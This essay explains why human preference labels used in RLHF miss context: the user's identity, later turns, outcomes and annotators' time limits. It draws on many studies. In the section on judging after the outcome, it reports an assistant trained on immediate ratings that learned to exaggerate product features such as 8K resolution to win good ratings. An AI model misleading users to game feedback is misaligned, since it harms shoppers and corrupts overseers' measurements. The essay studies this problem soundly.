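Researchers tried to restore the missing context by asking raters for one score per document, but the raters agreed poorly with each other, and the field settled on scoring segments with the document in view. That is a reasonable choice for anyone who wants repeatable scores, but showing raters the context doesn't guarantee that their labels will reflect it.

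### One step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organization Ought split up judgments that, unlike translations, had a single right answer. It wanted to know whether people who each see a small piece of an argument can together tell a good argument from a bad one. If so, people might be able to check arguments too long or technical for any of them to assess alone.

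An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, and a second expert chose quotations from the review to rebut it. Ought presented each argument at three depths:

- At depth 0, judges saw the claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with short quotations for and against it.
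- At depth 2, the argument had intermediate claims. Some judges assessed whether quotations supported one of these. Others assessed whether the intermediate claims, if true, supported the main claim.

Judges gave a probability for the single step they saw, without access to the review. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

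Accuracy was 0.55 at depth 0, 0.65 at depth 1 and 0.69 at depth 2. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 0.51. At least four people judged each step, and Ought chose after seeing the data how to combine their answers and how high the result had to be for a step to pass. It made these choices separately for each depth, looking for settings that let through few false claims. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence, so their 0.55 gives some idea of how much the fitting alone could raise accuracy.

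At depth 2, the chosen settings came close to letting the most skeptical judge decide each step. They accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but only 10 of the 24 true ones. If Ought instead took the median answer and required it to exceed 75%, accuracy fell to 0.55. Ought calls the method brittle and says its results don't establish a difference between depths 1 and 2.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the accuracies. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, one of whom had already graduated from college. A reader of the full review could work this out from clues scattered through it, but no short quotation could correct the impression left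 by "kids" and "brats".

Ought describes the pattern with conditional probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then P(S | q) can be above 0.6 while P(S | q, t) is below 0.1. A judge who sees only q and answers 60% has made no error, so adding judges wouldn't help.

Splitting can also lose evidence that no single piece contains. Another review on Ebert's site described a woman putting up with a racist at work, a man whose truck belches smoke in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph was clearly favorable, though no single sentence showed much about whether the film was good. That was hard to capture in an argument built from short quotations. Preferences about writing probably often depend on this kind of evidence, since a reply can be condescending or tedious even when none of its sentences is.

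Extending the result to preferences is an inference, because Ought's claims were factual. The experiment also had no group of ordinary judges who read the whole review, so it can't show how much the splitting reduced accuracy. The experts supplied the correct answers, but they had written the claims and were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose.

### Two seconds of behavior

The same problem arises when people judge something that unfolds over time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used an early version of RLHF to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. A person watched two clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said that they couldn't compare them. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

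Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on these answers to score every moment of behavior. They added up the scores within each clip and used the two totals in place of single scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

Short clips worked well for many tasks. With 700 human labels per task, the simulated robots learned nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true scoring rules. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour. They would have made far fewer comparisons in that time if they had judged whole runs. Backflips also suit short clips because a viewer can see in a second or two whether the robot is turning over.

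The program did worse on the game Q*bert, where it never learned to beat the first level with human labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to evaluate. They also found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Viewers needed some time to understand what was going on, and beyond that point, the time they took grew roughly in line with the clip's length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clip length beyond that point. This is a sensible way to save annotators' time, but a clip long enough to understand may still be too short to show whether the behavior leads to a good result.

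In the racing game Enduro, people apparently judged where a clip was heading as well as what had happened in it. They tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, even before the program had passed it. The program trained on their labels did better than one trained with the same learning method on the game's actual score, because random exploration rarely led to a successful pass.

### What is still within reach

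In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) formalised this possibility as an alternative to partial return, their term for the total reward earned within a clip. They argue that people also care about the situation in which the clip begins and ends. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip stops. Another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the second car's reward and the first car's crash would come after the clip ends.

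Their alternative assumes that people prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how much worse the behavior was than the best available. If chance plays no part in what happens, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (reward earned + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. Optimal behavior has a regret of zero.

Suppose two clips begin in a situation worth 10. In clip A, the program earns 2 and ends where it can earn nothing more. In clip B, it earns nothing but ends where it can still earn all 10.

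| | Reward earned | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 10 − (2 + 0) = 8 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − (0 + 10) = 0 |

Under partial return, A leads by 2, and the Bradley-Terry formula implies that 88% of people choose it. Under regret, B leads by 8, and practically everyone chooses B. The two models can also differ when both clips have the same partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two clips that both have a partial return of −2 but have regrets of 4 and 0. This happens, for instance, if every step has a reward of −1 and the first clip shows two steps away from the goal while the second shows two steps towards it.

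The conflict exists only because the clips stop early. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the models agree when both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, again assuming that chance plays no part. The starting values then cancel and the final values are zero, so only the rewards earned can differ. If A and B had run to the end of the task, B's total would have included the 10, or the viewer would have seen the program fail to collect it.

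Knox and colleagues tested which model better fits people's preferences, using a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move deducted a small amount. Crowd workers learned the rules, played the game, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

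The regret model predicted the choices modestly better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability each assigned to the choice a person actually made was 57%, 54% and 50%. Both models left most of the variation unexplained. When Knox and colleagues held the difference in partial return fixed, people still tended to favor the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, which is more direct evidence that they looked beyond the rewards in the clips.

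Programs trained on small sets of human preferences learned to drive near-optimally more often when the preference model assumed regret than when it assumed partial return. With large sets, both assumptions were good enough, although regret usually still did slightly better.

These people had just played the game and knew where the destination was. Regret assumes that annotators can recognize good behavior, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when annotators lack expertise. An annotator who doesn't know how a task normally continues has to guess the value of the situation at the end of a clip or ignore it. Two annotators with identical goals may then disagree about a clip because they expect different things to happen next, and the label doesn't record that reason.

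### One reply or the whole conversation

Developers of chat assistants usually make the segment a single step, which is one full reply. Knox and colleagues note that this was true of the best-known language models trained on human preferences. A reply contains far more than a frame of video, but it still ends before the user responds. Even in data from long conversations, the labels can cover a single reply. *Amulet* (2025) tests AI judges on conversations with at least four user messages, in which the preference labels cover only the last reply.

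The replies to the tenant's request could easily have the same values as clips A and B. A ready-made letter is worth 2 to her, but once she sends it she can no longer use the termination clause. A reply that is only a question about what her lease says on leaving early gives her nothing yet, but she can still get the full 10. An annotator who compares the two replies as finished products will choose the letter, while someone who had read both conversations to the end might choose the question.

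An annotator with enough foresight could judge a single reply correctly. If people judged every reply by its regret and knew the value of every continuation, picking the reply they favored each time would produce the best possible conversation. But they would have to know how the tenant would answer the assistant's question and whether the assistant would make good use of her answer. Regret compares a reply with the best possible continuation, and a real assistant may fall short of that. If the assistant would write the same letter after hearing about the clause, the question only wastes the tenant's time.

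Labels on single replies also don't show whether prolonging a conversation is good or bad. Knox and colleagues show that, under the partial-return model, adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves all preferences between clips of equal length unchanged. In their grid game, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 would make a program avoid its goal instead of hurrying to it. The constant does no harm if a developer treats each reply as a separate task. But if the developer adds up reply scores over a whole conversation, this arbitrary constant determines whether the assistant gains from prolonging it.

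Researchers have begun to train models on judgments of entire conversations rather than single responses, using methods described in the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025). *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) compares the two approaches in simulated educational dialogues, using 1,000 conversations for each pair of methods. All the methods that learned from conversation-level feedback significantly outperformed the single-turn baselines.

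The paper's explanation is that a turn-level label compares two replies on the same conversational path, so it gives no information about how that path compares with others. An assistant can choose the better reply at every turn and still follow the wrong path. For example, a tutor might explain each step of a solution clearly when the student needed to go back to an earlier topic.

Despite the paper's title, the preferences in this experiment came from a language model, Google's Gemini Ultra, not people. The result is therefore good evidence that the unit of judgment affects what an assistant learns, but it doesn't establish how often people's own turn-level and conversation-level preferences conflict. *InterMT* (2025) provides data for studying that question, with human annotations of text-and-image conversations at both levels and on nine dimensions.

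Giving annotators the earlier conversation solves only part of the problem. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) has an AI judge score one reply with the previous exchanges as input. The judge can then catch a reply that contradicts something the assistant said before, but it can't see whether the reply leads to a useful result later in the conversation.

Judging whole conversations also has drawbacks. Läubli and colleagues note that collecting as many ratings of documents as of sentences multiplies the cost by the number of sentences in a document, and the same problem applies to long conversations. A conversation with ten replies yields one label instead of ten, and that label doesn't identify which reply made the difference. The user's messages also differ between two conversations, so one may turn out better by luck. If one tenant happens to mention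 the termination clause without being asked, the assistant gets credit for a letter that takes it into account.

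## Judging without knowing the user or the outcome

An annotator who reads a whole conversation may still not know who was asking, why they asked, or what they did with the answer. Requests to chatbots often omit these details. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to sort 3,580 requests from five datasets into overlapping types. The model classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information. One of the paper's examples is "Is coffee good for you?" An answer that praises coffee's antioxidants may suit most people, but not someone with high blood pressure.

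### Guessing who asked

To compare two replies to such a request, an annotator has to imagine someone sending it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe this as an inference in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. The user writes a prompt that expresses part of their intent. The annotator infers an intent from the prompt and chooses the reply that better serves that intent.

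In one example from the literature, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply discusses nutrition and history, and the other discusses the pizza industry. The first is better for a nutrition class and the second for a business competition, but the prompt mentions neither. Two annotators with identical views about essays will disagree if they imagine different students. The dataset then contains one vote for each reply and no record of which student each annotator imagined.

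Pitis and colleagues also derive a limit on the error of a preference estimate. In words, it is

error ≤ (error in judging for the real user) + (difference between judging for the real user and for the imagined one)

They derived it for reward models, but the reasoning applies to human judges too. A housing lawyer might judge perfectly for any tenant she imagines and still give the wrong label because the actual tenant is not the one she imagined.

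Some evidence on how well strangers guess another person's view comes from emotion labeling, not AI preference data. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users submit 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions each expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six strangers then labeled each post. Strangers who shared the author's age group, gender and race had an average F1 score of 0.32, where 1 means they picked exactly the emotions the author did. Strangers who differed on at least two of these traits scored 0.28. Exact matches are hard with so many similar options, and a user's purpose may be easier to read than their mood. But the study recorded the author's own answer, which preference datasets usually lack.

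### A majority and an average

Correct guesses would not remove the problem. Suppose a terse answer is worth 1 point more than a full one to 60% of users, who only need a reminder. It is worth 5 points less to the other 40%, who will make an expensive mistake without the details. Each annotator imagines one user and chooses for that person, and the imagined users match the real ones in their proportions. The terse answer wins by 60 votes to 40, but its average value compared with the full answer is

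0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

A reward model trained on these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula scores the terse answer about 0.4 points higher, although the full answer would be better for users on average. The votes would be the same if the 40% lost only 1 point each, but the average would then be +0.2, and the terse answer would be the better choice for an assistant that can't tell the users apart.

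The votes also depend on how annotators deal with their uncertainty. If they all imagine the most typical user, they vote unanimously for the terse answer, but if they all average over everyone who might have sent the request, they vote unanimously for the full one. Pitis and colleagues suggest this averaging as an ideal for annotation, but it is hard for somebody working through a queue of strangers' questions.

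Less reliable annotators would give a better result here. If people made mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry formula implies, 27% of those choosing for the first group would pick the full answer by mistake. Hardly anyone choosing for the second group would make a mistake, because the gap between the two answers is so large for that group. The full answer would then win by about 56 to 44. When annotators only choose between two answers, the strength of a preference affects the votes only by changing how often annotators make mistakes, so votes from careful annotators don't show it.

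### How reward models combine different users

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, the user they imagined and the criterion they applied. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

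They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response:

B(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over all responses b

If every pair is compared equally often and there is enough data, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which is the same as ranking them by total wins. This rule put the wrong response first in Xing's example. With only two responses it is a majority vote, but with three or more, a response's rank depends on which other responses are being compared.

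Suppose the developer adds a padded version of the full answer that everyone likes less than the original. Only the 40% who need details prefer it to the terse answer.

| Response | Beats terse | Beats full | Beats padded | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The full answer now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about the terse and full answers. This result is right, but only by luck. If the developer had instead added a badly written terse answer, the original terse answer's lead would have doubled.

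Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is equivalent to averaging a response's percentile in each user's ranking. A response near the bottom of a user's ranking therefore counts about the same whether it would irritate that user or seriously harm them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model still ranks responses by their average value if the hidden context only adds independent noise that has the same distribution for every response and meets a mild condition. Ordinary lapses of attention might add noise of this kind. The terse answer doesn't fit this case, because its value varies greatly between users while the full answer is a safe choice for everyone.

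Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank options by their average value to people from comparisons alone, however many there are. Numerical ratings would do better in principle, since a model fitted to them by least squares learns the average. But this works only if one person's 5 means as much as another's, and a few people with extreme ratings could outweigh everyone else. The researchers warn that serving people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

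A bigger reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when groups of people have different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no choice of scores can remove.

### What the distributional method recovers

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a reward model to return a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version the model gives a mean and a variance, and in another it assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. Training adjusts these distributions so that scores drawn from them reproduce the recorded choices as closely as possible. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response.

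They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They mixed the two kinds of label without marking which was which. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness labels alone, 77% when it learned from harmlessness labels alone, and 53% when it learned from the mixture. The method therefore detected that some context was missing without any information about what it was.

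The distributions can also make a model more cautious. For prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help, the researchers paired a harmful reply with a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. The version with fixed scores did so 13% of the time when the researchers judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, versus 68% for the ordinary model. Judging replies this way would also favor the full answer over the terse one, if the model had learned how badly the terse answer can turn out.

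A wide distribution doesn't show who disagrees or why. The method also draws the two scores in a comparison independently, so it doesn't capture that the users who lose from the terse answer are the same ones who need the full one. The proof that comparisons don't always determine averages still applies, because the method learns only from comparisons.

Shen and colleagues try to recover more of the structure by learning several reward models from ordinary comparisons, then using context, such as a user's instructions, to weight them. They report better predictions of individual preferences, but in two of their three training datasets the differences came from mixing ratings on several criteria. That is a simpler kind of disagreement than the one between users who want terse answers and users who want full ones.

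### Telling the judge who asked

The most direct remedy is to give raters the missing context and see whether their verdicts change. Malaviya and colleagues did this by pairing each request with up to ten follow-up questions and one answer to each, all written by language models. One question, for example, was whether the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure. Human raters then compared replies from three pairs of AI models, with 100 requests per pair and three raters per comparison.

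When only the raters received the context, their agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, though none of these increases was statistically significant. They still favored the same AI model in every pair. For example, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context and by 51% to 41% with it. Language models acting as raters reversed their preference between these two models, favoring Gemini by 53% to 39% without context and GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it.

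Context could have changed many individual human verdicts even though the totals stayed stable, because the invented users varied from one request to the next and the changes could have gone in opposite directions. Human and model raters with context also gave surface features such as style and length as their reasons less often, by 5 to 7 points. However, the human raters with context also had to check both replies against every follow-up answer before choosing, which may explain some of the change in their agreement and their reasons.

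Human raters did switch to preferring GPT-4o, by 53% to 33%, when the models had the context while writing. But the raters were then judging different replies, so the switch mainly reflects how well each model used the context.

Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference between two replies. In a small check, people who saw the context chose the intended reply at least 95% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it 90% of the time when the context stated what mattered in a reply, but only 75% when the context described the user's situation and the model had to infer what mattered. Because the examples were designed to make context matter, they show that it can decide a preference, but not how often it does so in real requests.

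Their results on real votes from Chatbot Arena are less encouraging about guessed context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two replies, their own reward model's agreement with the voters rose only from 77% to 78%. Eight other models gained between 1 and 8 points. When GPT-4 could also see which reply the voter had chosen, their model's agreement reached 91%, but much of that gain may be circular, since the "context" could simply describe the winning reply. If plausible guesses made without seeing the vote add so little, asking annotators to guess more carefully may not help much either.

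Some models also ignored the context they received. Pitis and colleagues told them to rate bad replies highly, which should have reversed the usual preferences, but one version of Llama 3 still matched the original Chatbot Arena votes 70% of the time. This is a problem for developers who replace annotators with AI judges and expect a description of the user to guide the judges' ratings.

Later work suggests that missing context matters most for a minority of users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate the safety of health and financial advice from three leading chatbots. On a seven-point scale, the advice scored about 5 when the judge knew nothing about the user. When the judge knew the user's circumstances, the same advice scored 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, but 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable ones, such as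 people with large debts, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

Kempermann and colleagues also added up to five personal details to each prompt and collected new answers. They tried both the details that users said they were most likely to disclose and those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set fully closed the gap between the scores given with and without information about the user. The exact scores deserve little weight, because the judge was a language model that the researchers hadn't formally validated against people, and it may mark advice down whenever a profile mentions hardship. But if the pattern is right, these users are like the 40% in the terse-answer example, and their prompts won't always reveal it.

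### Judging after the outcome

An annotator who knows what the user needs still has to predict what will happen once the user follows the advice. Knox and colleagues' regret model, which counts the value still available at the end of a clip, assumes that people can make such predictions. With a chat assistant, the reply being judged can also influence the prediction, because a confident reply makes a good outcome seem likely.

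Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on immediate feedback therefore rewards an assistant for raising expectations. They propose hindsight simulation instead. After the conversation, a language model simulates what the user decides to do and how it turns out, and the judge rates the conversation after seeing that outcome. If an assistant falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may buy it, but the simulated outcome depends on the television's real features, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

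Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants both ways, using a language model as the judge. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features and had to ask the assistant about them. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

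| Assistant trained on | First rating | Rating in hindsight | Benefit to shopper | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A shopper's benefit is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price. The two assistants received nearly the same first ratings, though one of them left the average shopper worse off than if they had bought nothing. These shoppers rated their own conversations and knew exactly what they needed, so they can't have made this mistake by imagining the wrong user.

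The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is probably larger than it would be for most assistants, because this one had learned to win good ratings from people who didn't yet know the outcome. The training labels came from an AI judge, so the experiment shows how people's ratings change in hindsight but not what would happen if a developer trained on those human ratings.

Hindsight also works unusually well for shopping, because a product either has the required feature or doesn't, and the shopper finds out at once. The tenant might wait weeks for her landlord's answer. Luck can also mislead the judge, as it can with whole conversations, if the landlord releases her only because he wants to sell the flat.

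### Reading real users' conversations

OpenAI's contractors have more context than the tenant's annotator had. For what OpenAI calls Project Lily, they read a real user's prompt and summarize the request before they rate the replies. Cox reports that they also critique the replies and sometimes see the whole conversation. Above the prompt there is sometimes a "user memories summary", which outlines what the person has used the chatbot for before and may include where they live.

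Seeing the user's history could help a contractor a great deal. If the tenant had asked about her lease the week before, the contractor might learn that it has a termination clause. Pitis and colleagues found some support for using past behavior, though only with simulated users. Their reward model predicted 76% of a user's other preferences when given a profile inferred from 32 of that user's earlier choices, compared with 53% without a profile and 80% with the user's true profile.

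Writing down the user's intent is also better than leaving the annotator's guess unrecorded. If two contractors rate the same replies differently, their summaries could show whether they disagreed about the replies or about what the user wanted. But each summary is still a stranger's interpretation, and the annotator doesn't ask the user whether it is right or find out whether the advice worked.

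The reward model must also receive the extra context. If OpenAI gave it the prompt and the ratings but not the user's history, that history would become what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. Each label would suit its user better, but the reward model would still combine labels for users with different needs into one score.

Giving contractors this context puts users' privacy at risk. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers or remove too much. Cox found that some prompts contained sensitive details, and that some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. A better filter would reduce the risk but could also remove details the contractor needs. Removing the tenant's city makes her harder to identify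 but also hides which housing law applies to her.

It is also unclear how many users know about the reviews. OpenAI pointed to a help page after Cox's article appeared, according to The Next Web's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Next Web argues that a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case not involving OpenAI, obliges a company to inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual reader can't identify them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have since brought a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about the privacy of their chats.

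Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but only for users who have switched the setting on. Asking permission is fairer to users, though it probably changes whose conversations annotators see. People with debts, illnesses or legal trouble have good reason to refuse, and a wrong guess would often harm them most.

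## Time limits on each judgment

Annotators can have the full conversation and the user's history on the screen and still lack the time to use them. Few developers publish how long they allow for each judgment, so much of what outsiders know comes from the workers. For the 2025 report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

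### Five minutes for a task

An estimated task time can become a limit when workers aren't paid for going over it. A worker for the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule violations, although the video might last three hours. Pay stopped after five minutes, even if the review took ten. A former worker for the platform Outlier described tasks that were supposed to take five minutes on average but involved reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback. On some projects, a task expired when the time ran out, and the worker earned nothing for it.

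Limits like these leave annotators little time to think. At 250 words a minute, reading two 500-word replies takes four minutes. An annotator with five minutes then has one minute left to check facts, think about what the user needs and choose.

In a survey by Communications Workers of America, a third of respondents said they frequently skip tasks or pass them on every week because the estimated time is too short. Those tasks are presumably longer or harder than average, so if nobody else completes them, the dataset ends up with too few of the comparisons that need the most thought.

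The union campaigns for these workers. Its respondents also do jobs such as fact-checking and content moderation, so the percentages aren't specific to preference labeling. They also measure how workers feel about their accuracy rather than their actual accuracy. But other reporting is consistent with them. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarizes a September 2025 *Guardian* investigation in which a Google rater described pressure to work faster while she dealt with answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

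Google replied that its raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google had earlier given TechCrunch a similar answer, quoted by Android Authority, in which it called the combined ratings "a helpful data point". If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's measurements of its models without becoming training data. They could still influence a model indirectly if Google used them to choose between versions.

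Annotators who are paid a flat amount per task have a reason to hurry even without a timer, because someone who finishes in half the time earns twice as much per hour. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) describes this payment method as the most popular in crowdsourcing, largely because it is the default on most platforms.

### What an annotator loses by deciding sooner

Psychologists often explain choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model, which shows why faster decisions tend to be less accurate. In this model, an annotator comparing two replies accumulates evidence while reading. A running total starts at zero, rises with evidence for the better reply and falls with evidence for the worse one. The annotator chooses the better reply if the total reaches a threshold a before −a, and the worse reply if it reaches −a first.

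The drift v is the average rate at which the total rises, and s measures the random fluctuations around it. The chance of choosing the better reply is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

and the average time to decide is

T = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Suppose the drift is 0.5 per minute and s is 1. An annotator in a hurry settles for less evidence, which means a lower threshold.

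| Threshold | Chance of choosing the better reply | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3 minutes |
| 1 | 73% | 55 seconds |
| 0.5 | 62% | 15 seconds |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 reduces accuracy by 15 percentage points and time by 70%. If reading took no time, an annotator paid a flat rate per task could more than triple their hourly earnings this way.

The model also leads to the Bradley-Terry formula if drift is proportional to Δ, the difference in value between the two options. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers often assume this. If v = kΔ, where k is how readily the annotator picks up the difference, the log-odds of a correct choice are (2ak/s²) × Δ. This is Xing's formula with no pull either way and with attention β equal to 2ak/s², so a lower threshold has the same effect on choices as lower attention. If the lower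 threshold reduces β by the same factor for every comparison, the reward model's scores move closer together by that factor and the ranking stays correct.

Extra labels can also make up for errors of this kind. If five annotators with a threshold of 1 vote on a pair, the majority chooses the better reply about 88% of the time, as often as one annotator with a threshold of 2. The five spend a total of about 4.6 minutes deciding, compared with 3 minutes for the one, and each of them also has to read both replies, so hurrying annotators doesn't necessarily save money. But more votes can remove most of the errors that hurrying causes, because the majority of 25 such annotators is right 99% of the time.

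*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that an annotator may have no preference at all. The developer still gets a label in that case, because random fluctuations eventually carry the total to one threshold or the other even when the drift is zero.

### When the quickest evidence is misleading

The formula assumes that drift stays constant throughout a judgment, but annotators notice some features of a reply much sooner than others. They see its length and format at a glance and notice fluency and a confident tone within a few sentences, but they may need minutes to find out whether the advice is right.

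Suppose an annotator in the tenant's case spends the first minute noticing that reply B is warm and ready to send, which gives a drift of 0.5 per minute towards B. The annotator then starts thinking about the lease, and the drift becomes 1 per minute towards reply A, which tells the tenant to check for a termination clause. For simplicity, suppose also that there is no threshold, s is 1, and the annotator picks whichever reply is ahead when time runs out. The annotator chooses A 81% of the time with three minutes, but only 31% with one minute.

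When annotators have only one minute each, collecting more labels makes the result worse. The majority of 25 annotators chooses A only about 2% of the time. A developer who saw 17 of the 25 choose the other response would reasonably conclude that people prefer it. Training an assistant on hurried judgments can therefore reward convincing errors, because annotators don't penalize errors they don't have time to find.

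The labels may show no sign of the problem. Suppose every reply has a fixed appeal b at first glance in addition to its real value R. The log-odds that annotators choose A over B are then

β(R_A − R_B) + (b_A − b_B)

and a Bradley-Terry reward model can fit them perfectly by giving each reply a score of βR + b. Xing points out that such a model fits the data without measuring what the developer wanted. Looking for circular votes, as Xing did in Chatbot Arena, wouldn't reveal the problem, because these choices contain no more circularity than chance would produce.

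If a shorter limit lowers β but leaves the appeal unchanged, the majority can switch from A to B while the preferences look just as orderly. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate real value, attention and first-glance appeal without further assumptions, so a developer has to measure something besides choices.

### What response times reveal

The time an annotator takes to answer may indicate how strong their preference is, and annotation software can record it at no extra cost. In the drift-diffusion model, a larger difference in value between two options produces a faster drift and so a quicker decision. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research consistent with this, which found that people choose faster between foods when their preference is stronger and take longer to choose between gambles when they are nearly indifferent.

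Xing measured how much response times add, using data from a perceptual experiment. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference for every choice. Participants took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

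A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question with even odds.) The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is small but hundreds of times as much as the choice carried.

Participants also differed in sensitivity. At the smallest difference, the fitted curves imply that the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. For a given difference, an extra second spent looking at one bar went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. Looking longer may have influenced the choice, but people may also look longer at a bar they are already inclined to choose.

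Response times were much less informative in real preference data. Kaufmann and colleagues studied MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared replies from language models, with four annotations for each pair. They used agreement among the four as a proxy for the strength of the preference. Quicker answers went with more agreement, as expected, but the correlation was very weak, at −0.05 overall and typically −0.08 within a single annotator's work. Response time correlated much more strongly with the length of the text, at 0.47.

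Kaufmann and colleagues also tried to use the times in training. Their method, ResponseRank, trains a reward model to learn both which reply won each comparison and which of several preferences are stronger. In simulations where quicker answers indicated stronger preferences, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. They also trained reward models on MultiPref and evaluated them with RewardBench 2, a standard test.

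| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Choices alone | 52.6 |
| Choices and response times | 47.2 |
| Choices and random strengths | 47.7 |
| Choices and annotator agreement | 55.6 |

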